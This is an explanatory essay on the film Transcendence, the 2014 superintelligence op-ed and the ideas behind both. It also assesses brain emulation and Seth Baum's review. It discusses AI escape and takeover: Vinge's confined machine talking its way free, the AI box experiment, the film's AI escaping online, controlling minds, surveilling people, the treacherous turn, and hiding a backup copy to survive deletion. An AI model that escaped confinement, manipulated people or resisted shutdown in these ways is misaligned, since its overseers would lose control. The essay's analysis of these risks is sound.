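# The 2014 film Transcendence and the op-ed on superintelligence by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

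## What was being said about superintelligence before the spring of 2014?

In *Transcendence*, a thriller that Warner Bros. released in April 2014, Johnny Depp plays an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher whose mind ends up inside a computer. Four scientists, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, used the film as the occasion for an op-ed. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. The Huffington Post published the op-ed in April, and the British newspaper The Independent published it on 1 May. It drew on existing ideas, some almost fifty years old. By 2014 these ideas had their own vocabulary and a handful of small institutes devoted to them, but their reputation among AI researchers was doubtful.

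### The ideas and their names

The usual definition of superintelligence came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The definition concerns only ability, so the intellect could be a digital computer or a mass of cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. A company does not qualify, even though it can do much that no single employee could, because it is not one intellect and does many things worse than a person.

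In 1965, before this definition existed, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, described how such a machine might come about. He argued that a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being would also surpass people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

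The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that writers who quote Good tend to drop that proviso. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also reports that Good changed his mind. Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, written for an award ceremony but not read aloud there, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

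In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. John von Neumann had used the same word in the 1950s, though apparently about ordinary technical progress. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come about through computers alone, large networks, close links between people and machines, or improvements to the human brain.

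Vinge's essay is much darker than the later reputation of the word "singularity". He faulted Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequences of the idea, and he counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes. He also did not expect precautions to work. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The singularity and the danger from AI therefore began as one subject, whatever happened to public discussion in 2014.

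The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to separate them. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* defined the singularity, according to a notice in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), as a future period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He dated it to about 2045, and expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the arithmetic behind the later date. Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy that much capacity by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

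The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is that, as AI Impacts notes, he gave no clear reason why a billionfold excess should mark the threshold when new hardware would already match all human brainpower in the early 2030s. His forecast also required software to keep pace with hardware, but he argued only that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, without showing that it would arrive in time.

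Mind uploading, on which the plot of *Transcendence* depends, is a different route to a thinking machine. It means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford, called it "currently only a theoretical technology". It is attractive because nobody would have to understand how a brain produces intelligence. If their hypothesis is right, it would be enough to record the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. Uploading could lead to superintelligence through speed, because a faithful copy on a fast computer would have the original person's abilities but could do years of thinking in far less time. Engineers might then improve its design as well.

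Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about the subject, defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. A soft takeoff would give people time to notice and correct mistakes. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, because faster chips alone would double a machine's speed of thought every eighteen months or so, and one machine could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. But in a 2008 postscript, he gave less than even odds to superintelligence by 2033.

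Later in 2014, in the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the disagreement over speed into a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the book, sets out as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. Once the machine does the work itself, optimization power grows with every improvement, and whether that produces an explosion depends on recalcitrance. Progress accelerates if each further gain is no harder than the last, but is only steady if the difficulty rises as fast as the machine's skill. Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not argue for the assumption that difficulty would rise more slowly than skill.

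*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collected a long exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI safety researcher. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky thought such a jump likely, partly because a small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans had made an enormous difference in ability. Hanson doubted that one system would outpace the rest of the world in this way.

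The last term is existential risk, which Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined as a risk that, if the worst happened, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terrible war from which humanity recovers falls outside the definition. Bostrom ranked the sudden ways humanity could end roughly by probability and placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a simulation that someone switches off. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example doesn't require the machine to hate anyone, which sets it apart from most films on the subject.

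### The four authors and the AI of their day

The AI of early 2014 could do none of this. The op-ed's examples of recent landmarks were self-driving cars, the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri (Apple), Google Now and Cortana (Microsoft). The list now looks dated. The four authors saw these products as signs of heavy investment and a maturing theory, and expected later achievements to far surpass them.

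The version of the op-ed in The Independent ends with a note on its authors. Hawking directed research in applied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge and had won a Fundamental Physics Prize for work on quantum gravity. Tegmark was a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had written *Our Mathematical Universe*. Wilczek, also a physicist at MIT, had shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force. Russell was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. Calling the op-ed a physicists' warning therefore overlooks Russell, the one author who worked on AI.

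The authors complained that little serious research on the long-term questions went on outside non-profit institutes, and they named four.

- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was the work of the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* relates. It studied threats to the survival of the species, AI among them.
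- Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. By the account of the Future of Humanity Institute itself, it brought philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together on "big-picture questions for human civilization". It closed in April 2024.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked on how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
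- The Future of Life Institute was brand new, and Tegmark was one of its founders.

Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, according to a University of Cambridge notice (2014) published within days of the second printing. The author note in The Independent does not include this tie.

MIRI's history bears on when talk of the singularity gave way to talk of risk. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it changed the name because it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and the two had agreed to avoid confusion between their brands. Researchers had also told the institute that they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, which is at least weak evidence that the word "singularity" put academics off. The institute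 was already concerned with danger before the change. In an earlier paper, it dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and argued that the danger lay in an AI's indifference, because people need scarce resources to live and an AI might use those resources for something else.

### What AI researchers thought

On 28 February 2014, seven weeks before the film opened, two interviewers spoke to Russell for GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that was looking into the social effects of AI. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarises his main points and is not a transcript, but it gives a fair idea of how a senior researcher saw the field just before the publicity began.

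Russell thought the case for waiting had weakened over the previous five to ten years. Progress had sped up in many parts of AI, and a company could earn billions of dollars from a small improvement in an algorithm. He expected the effects to be good on balance but very uncertain. Yet there was hardly any research on the risks. The US Air Force had a programme for testing autonomous systems, but its purpose was narrowly military, and the Cambridge centre was still at an early stage. Russell had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s, and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested in where their work might lead.

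He had several explanations for this. The subject had long belonged to fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that mostly lacked technical credentials, so some researchers did not take it seriously. Others took any mention of risk as an attack on the field by people who feared technology. Working on distant problems also took time away from current projects. Russell thought the defensive colleagues had the trade-off backwards. He compared AI with nuclear power, arguing that society would tolerate the technology only if it looked safe and that reckless deployment would lose the benefits.

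Russell also mentioned an earlier panel on the subject, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. By his account, its primary conclusion was that such technology lay too far off to be of present concern. Russell was not a member of the panel and is not among the 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the study in 2008 as the association's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had three groups, one on long-term fears, one on nearer problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI, and one on law and ethics. The members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

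The chairs' interim report is both more dismissive than Russell's summary and more open. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel thus judged these things unlikely, which goes further than calling them remote. The group dealing with the long-term fears suggested a campaign to tell the public so. But the panel also saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was. Horvitz and Selman placed Kurzweil at the utopian end of popular opinion and the robots of novels and films at the catastrophic end, and treated both as excesses of outsiders. They also remarked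 that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, a view Russell no longer held by 2014.

According to GiveWell's record of his views, Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks. Part of the difficulty was specifying what a machine should value. Nobody knew how to write down a goal that would never lead a machine to an unacceptable decision, and teaching the goal by reward left a similar problem, because someone must still define when the machine earns the reward. Russell distinguished between a system that acts in the world and one that only checks whether propositions are true. He thought the second kind less dangerous, since people would have to choose to act on its answers, and possibly useful for checking the design of the first. Experts disagreed on whether anyone could state formally what a safe design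 was.

He proposed that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two to work out a framework. They would then need a few years to publish it and turn it into useful results. After that, a government funder such as the National Science Foundation might pay for a full research programme. He thought earlier government funding was conceivable but unlikely.

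## What happens in Transcendence, and how realistic is it?

Russell had told GiveWell that the field lacked any framework for judging whether a powerful AI was safe. The researchers in *Transcendence* also lack one, but they launch their AI anyway because one of them is dying. Apart from the love story, the plot is a series of decisions about this one AI, and the characters make most of them in a hurry.

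### The plot

Will Caster (Johnny Depp) and his wife Evelyn (Rebecca Hall) work on AI in Berkeley, California. Their supercomputer, the Physically Independent Neural Network (PINN), can already hold a conversation. They refuse public funding, while their mentor Joseph Tagger (Morgan Freeman) runs his group at a national laboratory. At a conference, Will predicts that a sentient machine will soon have more analytic power than everyone ever born combined, and asks the audience to imagine that it also has human emotions and self-awareness. In IMDb's wording, he says, "Some scientists refer to this as 'the Singularity.' I call it 'Transcendence.'" The terms differ slightly in meaning because the film focuses on the machine's feelings, which Vinge's singularity did not require.

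After the talk, a member of the extremist group Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) shoots Will with a polonium-laced bullet. Other members attack AI laboratories around the country. Will has at most a month to live.

Evelyn decides to upload Will. Prisco (2014) recounts in *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* that one of the murdered researchers had recently uploaded a monkey. Evelyn steals PINN's quantum processors and works in an abandoned warehouse with their friend Max Waters (Paul Bettany), who suspects that the result will only imitate Will. After Will's body dies, the copy wakes, starts rewriting its own code and asks for an internet connection. Max wants to shut it down, and Evelyn sends him away.

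She connects the copy to the internet when RIFT comes for the equipment. It escapes over a satellite link, spreads to other computers and makes a fortune on the stock market. Vice compared the moment to the "Busy Child", James Barrat's name for an AI that escapes its makers, and to the "AI box" experiment, in which people act out an AI's attempts to talk its way out of confinement. Vinge's imaginary prisoner got out by giving helpful advice, but Will hardly needs to persuade anyone, because armed men are on their way and his widow has minutes to choose.

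Two years later, Evelyn and the uploaded Will have built an underground research centre in Brightwood, a remote desert town, that makes breakthroughs in medicine, energy and nanotechnology. Sick people come for treatment, and Will's nanoparticles heal them and make them stronger, but also let him connect to their minds and control them. Tagger and an FBI agent visit and conclude that he is raising an army, and the government starts working with RIFT. Westfahl (2014) notes in *The Colossus of Northern California* that Evelyn loses faith in Will because she discovers that he constantly monitors her body and can tell that she is becoming afraid of him.

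Max, whom RIFT kidnapped and eventually won over, helps write a virus to delete the uploaded Will. Because Will has spread through the world's networked computers, the virus will bring them down too. Evelyn infects herself so that Will will take in the virus when he uploads her. He meets her in a newly printed human body and immediately knows she is carrying it. Artillery fire destroys much of his power supply and fatally wounds her. He has enough power left either to heal Evelyn or to upload the virus, and a RIFT leader threatens to kill Max unless he uploads it. Evelyn asks Will to save Max. Will uploads the virus, he and Evelyn die, and the power and the internet fail around the world.

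The film opens and closes three years after the blackout, when Max visits the Casters' garden. Will had put up a copper Faraday cage there, a mesh that blocks radio signals, to keep mobile phones from working. A drop of water falls from a sunflower and cleans a puddle of oil, which shows that some of the nanoparticles have survived inside the cage. In CinemaBlend's *Transcendence Director Explains The Twist Ending*, director Wally Pfister said that everything Will did was for Evelyn, who had wanted to repair the damage people had done to nature, and that Max failed to see this. Pfister also said he wanted viewers to be confused about which side to take.

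### Production and reception

Jack Paglen's script appeared on the 2012 Black List, a survey of well-liked unproduced screenplays. The film reached cinemas two years later, which the Motion Picture Association's *A Silicon God* (2014) describes as every new screenwriter's dream. Pfister, the director, was an Oscar-winning cinematographer who had shot Christopher Nolan's films but had never directed a film himself. He wrote eight uncredited drafts of the script, and Nolan joined as an executive producer.

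Two scientists from the University of California, Berkeley advised the film: Jose Carmena, a neuroscientist, and Michel Maharbiz, an electrical engineer who specialised in nanotechnology. According to Zeitchik in the *Los Angeles Times*, they spent ten hours going through the script line by line with Pfister. Westfahl, a scholar of science fiction, complained that nobody seemed to have talked to a computer scientist. Strictly speaking that is wrong, since Maharbiz held a post in electrical engineering and computer sciences, but neither man specialised in building or controlling advanced AI. Russell, who did work on that, taught at the same university. The Conversation's *Business is waking up to the idea of deep learning* later called him Will Caster's "real life equivalent".

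Elon Musk does appear in the film, playing himself in the conference audience. Vice noted in a round-up of his cameos that he sits quietly and listens to Bettany. Pfister shot the film in the summer of 2013, about a year before Musk's best-known early warnings about AI.

*Transcendence* cost between $100 million and $150 million. It opened across the United States on 18 April 2014 and took $10.9 million in its first weekend, placing fourth at the box office. It took $103 million worldwide, including $23 million from the United States and Canada and about $20 million from China. Prisco concluded that the film had recovered its costs, but cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales. Deadline Hollywood, a trade news site, thought the film could lose as much as $100 million, though a loss of about $35 million was more realistic.

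Only 19 per cent of the 228 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. Flick Filosopher's *Transcendence review* (2014) dismissed the film as "ignorant fears" about computer science. Chace, who writes about AI and admired the film, reported in *Movie review* that cinemas were half empty. The British critic Mark Kermode wrote in the film's defence, while admitting that it had taken a "critical kicking", and Richard Roeper of the *Chicago Sun-Times* gave it an A. Prisco blamed the bad reviews on critics who disliked a story in which the machine turns out to be good, but most of the complaints were about plot holes and storytelling.

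Few people liked Transcendence, so it is unlikely to have changed how the public talked about AI. Its marketing also still used the older vocabulary, since Warner Bros. called the second trailer "Singularity".

### Could anyone upload Will Caster?

Russell and Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, discussed the film on the radio on 9 May 2014, in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies*. An article based on the interviews, The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines*, reports that both men found the upload absurd. Russell called it "the most difficult part to swallow". He estimated that the characters attach about 25 electrodes to Will's scalp and drill a little into his brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so that is one electrode for every three or four billion.

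Koch also said that memories lie in the synapses, the contact points between nerve cells, and that a brain has around a quadrillion of them. (Other estimates are nearer 100 trillion.) Nobody knew how detailed a copy of them would have to be. If it had to include every molecule in each synapse, science was "almost infinitely far removed" from doing it. Researchers could not yet accurately simulate even a worm with 302 neurons.

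The advisers knew about the problem. Carmena told Sloan Science and Film that the story really called for opening Will's skull, and that the scene was a compromise between looking like neurosurgery and being suitable for a PG-13 film. Carmena's laboratory recorded neurons and translated their activity into an intention, such as moving a cursor. He saw a "huge leap" from there to uploading experience, and didn't know whether anyone could upload even a monkey. Maharbiz had co-written a paper on whether it was physically possible to record every neuron in a mouse's brain, which found that existing methods fell far short.

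More electrodes would not have been enough, because an emulation needs the brain's wiring as well as its electrical activity. To map that wiring realistically, Evelyn would have had to slice up her husband's brain after his death. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in three stages. First, researchers record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. After it dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace every connection to produce a wiring diagram, called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model from the connectome and adjust it until it behaves like the recordings.

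The field has advanced a lot since 2014, though mostly in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count a brain as fully recorded when instruments track more than 90 per cent of its neurons individually and at the same time, which nobody has done in any species. The table shows how far researchers had got by late 2025.

| Animal | Wiring | Activity and models |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), about 300 neurons | About ten connectomes from individual worms | Recordings of about half the neurons; models that crawl |
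| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, with tracing and correction under way | Recordings that cover about 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | Complete connectomes of both sexes | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Recordings of up to a million neurons in the cortex |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Recordings from tiny regions, in clinical settings only |

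Koch's worm is still the best test. A team published the first diagram of its wiring in 1986, and OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can move but does not yet seek out food by smell or learn. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, reproduces the animal's zigzag crawl and some simple responses to its senses. So Koch's remark is no longer quite fair, but nobody has a faithful copy of the worm almost forty years after the wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues give one reason, which is that signals often take routes the wiring doesn't predict, because some pass through chemicals released outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues found this when they activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signal travelled between 23,433 pairs. A perfect map of Will's synapses might miss such signals too.

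The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 for the zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more tangled. The images of the brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to uploading a mind. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model is the size of a human brain but does not copy any particular person's. The team derived it from magnetic resonance scans, which are far too coarse to show single synapses, and their program regenerates synapses by rule as needed instead of storing them. The model could help with research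 on brain disorders, but it contains no one's memories. Claims about smaller brains also need care. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a 2026 article in *The Verge* headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

Bettany asked a professor at the California Institute of Technology how far-fetched the script was. The professor said it was thirty years away, which means the early 2040s (Refinery29, 2014). Some later forecasts are not much more cautious. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) predicts a coarse digital twin of a mouse brain within five years and a working twin of a human brain in about twenty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom an estimate of about a 50 per cent chance by 2064, which depends heavily on how much biological detail matters. But a working model of a generic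 human brain would be much easier to build than a copy of one particular man, and the state of worm brain emulation is a reason to distrust the earlier dates for either.

Max's suspicion that the machine only imitates Will matches the technical distinction between a simulation and an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. Max could have run this test in the warehouse, with Evelyn judging the answers.

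He could not have tested for consciousness in the same way. When Tagger asks PINN, and later the uploaded Will, to prove that it is self-aware, each replies by asking whether Tagger can prove that he is. Westfahl takes the identical replies as a clue that the upload is only a simulation of a person. Koch thought programmers would some day build machines that act as if they have feelings and say that they do, but that nobody could tell whether they really did without an agreed theory of consciousness. Russell said that if someone offered him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back because he would have no idea how to begin.

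### The nanoparticles and the runaway machine

The second half of the film has worse physics than the first. Barney Pell, an AI expert who reviewed it for the technology site *Recode* on 1 May 2014, objected that its self-organising particles "could quite possibly violate laws of physics". Maharbiz, who had advised on the film, said that the scenes broke "tons of laws of thermodynamics". His example was the solar panels, which the particles rebuild almost at once after an attack. Rebuilding them that fast would take far more power than the particles could plausibly have. He said that nanotechnology was already in paint and potato chips, and that researchers were making patterned surfaces to record from cells, but that none of it resembled the swarm on screen.

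Maharbiz was also amused that the uploaded Will escapes over the satellite link in 32 seconds. Even if each of 100 trillion synapses took only one byte, the link would have to carry about three terabytes a second.

In his Huffington Post review of 29 April 2014, *Transcendence: An AI Researcher Enjoys Watching His Own Execution*, Russell called some of the film's technical details "a non-starter" but thought superhuman AI quite possible. He wrote that AI researchers should take seriously the possibility that their work will succeed, as nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had needed to before them. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek likewise allowed in their op-ed that a real transition might play out differently from the one in the film.

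Russell was worried about what the copy does when it wakes. He told the radio audience that a machine that can improve its own software and hardware has "no limit to how smart it can become". His argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because Russell, like Good, gave no reason to think that further improvements would stay easy to find. His more modest point, that people would find it very hard to predict or control what a much more intelligent system would do, is easier to defend. Koch agreed about the danger and put it within the next fifty to a hundred years. Neither man's worry depended on uploading, and forecasters in the 2020s have concentrated on machine learning, which doesn't require copying anyone's brain.

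The virus is another weak point. Will recognises it as soon as Evelyn arrives and accepts it knowingly, so Flick Filosopher is wrong to complain that a superintelligence falls for a trick it should have countered in a nanosecond. Westfahl makes the better objection that anyone in Will's position who heard about the virus would first hide a spare copy of himself on a machine with no internet connection. Will shows no sign of having done so, apart from the particles in the garden, which seem to have survived by luck.

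### Were the characters right to destroy him?

By the end, nearly everyone in the story agrees that Will must be stopped. In *Film Review*, written for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Seth Baum (2014) asked whether they were right. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank.

He first noticed how badly the decisions went before that point. RIFT keeps bringing about what it wants to prevent. Will is uploaded only because a RIFT gunman shot him, and Evelyn rushes him onto the internet only because RIFT members raid the house. When the group later tries to horrify people with a video of a patient lifting 800 pounds, new volunteers sign up for the treatment. Baum thought real decisions to launch an AI might be hasty for other reasons, such as competition between developers or a catastrophe that an AI might avert.

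He also called the uploaded Will "a fairly soft takeoff", although the first minutes look like a hard one, as the machine rewrites itself and escapes the same night. Two years later, Will still depends on a power supply that artillery can hit, and his opponents have had time to inspect his base, change sides and write a virus. Many commentators expected a real superintelligence to leave them no such opening. Baum points out that the plan works only because Will consents to it, so it would have failed against the kind of machine his opponents feared.

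Baum sets out seven considerations, which amount to the following.

1. Civilisation probably needs the internet and other electronics to build a good AI, settle space or reach anything else of very high value.
2. Without them, humanity can last on Earth for at most about a billion years.
3. With them, it could spread into space and last many orders of magnitude longer.
4. The uploaded Will was himself an AI and was moving towards outcomes of this kind.
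5. He seems sentient and happy, though nobody can be sure.
6. He made people healthier, stronger and at least as happy, and he cleaned up the environment.
7. Given that record, he would more likely than not have gone on improving the world.

The film leaves unclear whether the electronics are gone for good, and Baum's verdict on the characters depends on the answer. If the loss is permanent, he concludes, they made a terrible mistake, because they gave up any chance of a future in space for at most a billion years without electronics. If it is temporary, they were right, because people gained time to rebuild, think more carefully and launch a better AI. A delay of some decades hardly matters beside the lengths of time in his premises.

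Both conclusions follow if the premises hold, but the argument for keeping Will depends more on the seventh than it first appears. Baum gives no numbers, so suppose that a good future in space is worth a thousand times as much as humanity's remaining time without electronics. If the worst Will could do is end history, keeping him is the better bet as long as the chance that he turns out well is above 0.1 per cent. But a machine that can control people's minds might also create a future as bad as the good one is good. In that case, the chance that he turns out well must be at least slightly above 50 per cent. Baum's "more likely than not" is then barely enough, and slightly more doubt about Will's character would reverse the conclusion.

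There is a lot to doubt in Will's record, which covers two years when he still needed Evelyn's help and his patients' goodwill. A machine with bad aims would have had good reason to behave just as well during that time. In *Superintelligence*, published that summer, Bostrom called this problem the "treacherous turn": a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. The record is also worse than Baum's sixth premise suggests, because the premise leaves out Will's control over the patients he cured and his surveillance of Evelyn. Baum was counting benefits, but someone who cares about consent would not judge Will by health and happiness alone.

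Will's human character is weak evidence too. He began to rewrite his code as soon as he woke, so with every revision the Casters' friends could infer less from what they knew about the man. Pfister joked that someone might upload a person with "a couple of screws loose", such as the serial killer Ted Bundy. Pfister's explanation of the ending, that Will did everything for Evelyn, is not very reassuring either. If it is right, the fate of the world depended on one marriage, and nobody knew what Will would want after Evelyn died.

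The best evidence in Will's favour is the way he dies. He could have refused the virus and healed his wife, but he gave up both their lives to save a friend who had turned against him. A machine that was only pretending to be good would hardly have done that. This supports Maharbiz's view that "in the end the machine wasn't so bad", but the characters could not have had this evidence when they made their plan, so their seventh premise was little better than a guess.

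Baum thought the loss might be permanent. Westfahl wrote that the world had gone back to a pre-technological state "at least temporarily", and TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, notes that one American city has phone service. Engineers would still have their knowledge and the books they learned from after a virus deleted software. Recovery therefore seems much more likely than a billion years without electronics, which by Baum's reasoning favours the characters.

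The characters could not be certain how Will would turn out, though. Suppose he had a 60 per cent chance of turning out well and a later, more careful launch would have an 80 per cent chance. If a bad AI merely ends history, destroying Will is right only when the chance of permanent loss is below about 25 per cent. If a bad AI can be as bad as a good one is good, the characters can accept a risk of up to about 67 per cent, because avoiding a bad AI then matters much more.

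Baum's case for destroying Will also depends on people making a wiser decision next time. He thought they probably would, because they could now vividly imagine what an AI might do. But earlier in the same review, he notes that people often overestimate an unfamiliar risk once they can imagine it. Survivors of a worldwide blackout might ban AI for good, and if civilisation needs AI to reach space, a permanent ban would be almost as bad as a permanent loss of electronics. The blackout would also kill many people who depend on hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries, and Baum's premises do not include these deaths.

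It is also unclear whether anyone will get to decide again. The particles in the garden can still clean water. If they carry enough of Will to rebuild him, he may return before people have decided whether they want him.

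## What does the op-ed argue, and does the argument hold?

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek took only one idea from the plot of *Transcendence*, that a machine might one day be far more intelligent than people. They do not mention uploading. The Independent's version, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, sets out their argument in seven short paragraphs.

1. AI research is advancing rapidly, with unprecedented investment and increasingly mature theory behind it, and the coming decades will probably bring far greater achievements.
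2. The benefits could be huge, because human intelligence produced everything civilisation has to offer and AI could magnify that intelligence.
3. Some risks are close. Armed forces are considering weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves, and in the medium term AI may bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation.
4. No law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.
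5. A machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as Good realised in 1965, so an explosive transition is possible.
6. Such technology could outdo people in finance, invention, persuasion and weapons design. Its long-term impact therefore depends on whether people can control it at all.
7. Little serious research on these questions goes on outside a few non-profit institutes, although humanity would hardly be so casual about a message from approaching aliens.
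8. Everyone should therefore ask what they can do now to improve the chances of getting the benefits and avoiding the risks.

This conclusion is much milder than the opening remark about the worst mistake in history. The authors do not say that superintelligence is likely or will be hostile, nor do they ask anyone to stop building AI. Several of their premises therefore need only be possible, not probable.

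### Progress, benefits and weapons

The prediction about progress came true. The AI systems of 2026 far surpass Siri and the *Jeopardy!* computer. The authors were less right about the theory. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains that modern methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, a simple process that is hard to interpret. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still thought it likely that within a decade researchers would move back towards systems built on logic and probability, whose knowledge people can inspect. So far they have not. The difficulty of interpreting current systems strengthens the op-ed's worry about control, because engineers will find it harder to control a machine whose workings they cannot read.

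The benefits are harder to judge, because the op-ed lists hopes (the end of war, disease and poverty) without giving an estimate. Russell later estimated the value of one part, raising everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to grow from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth 674 / 0.05, or about $13,500 trillion today. The calculation assumes no inventions beyond machines that can do all the work people already know how to do. But it leaves out politics, and Russell conceded that companies or countries might hoard the technology. Ending war is a still weaker example of a benefit, since human intelligence also produced the weapons.

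The warning about autonomous weapons is the easiest to check. According to GiveWell, Russell said in February 2014 that US policy required a human operator to authorise each drone strike, but engineers could easily change the drones to find and kill targets by themselves. Such weapons needed only a combination of existing technologies, so he thought they would be easier to build than rescue drones or flying ambulances. He thought a meaningful treaty might be possible because military thinkers disagreed about how useful the weapons were.

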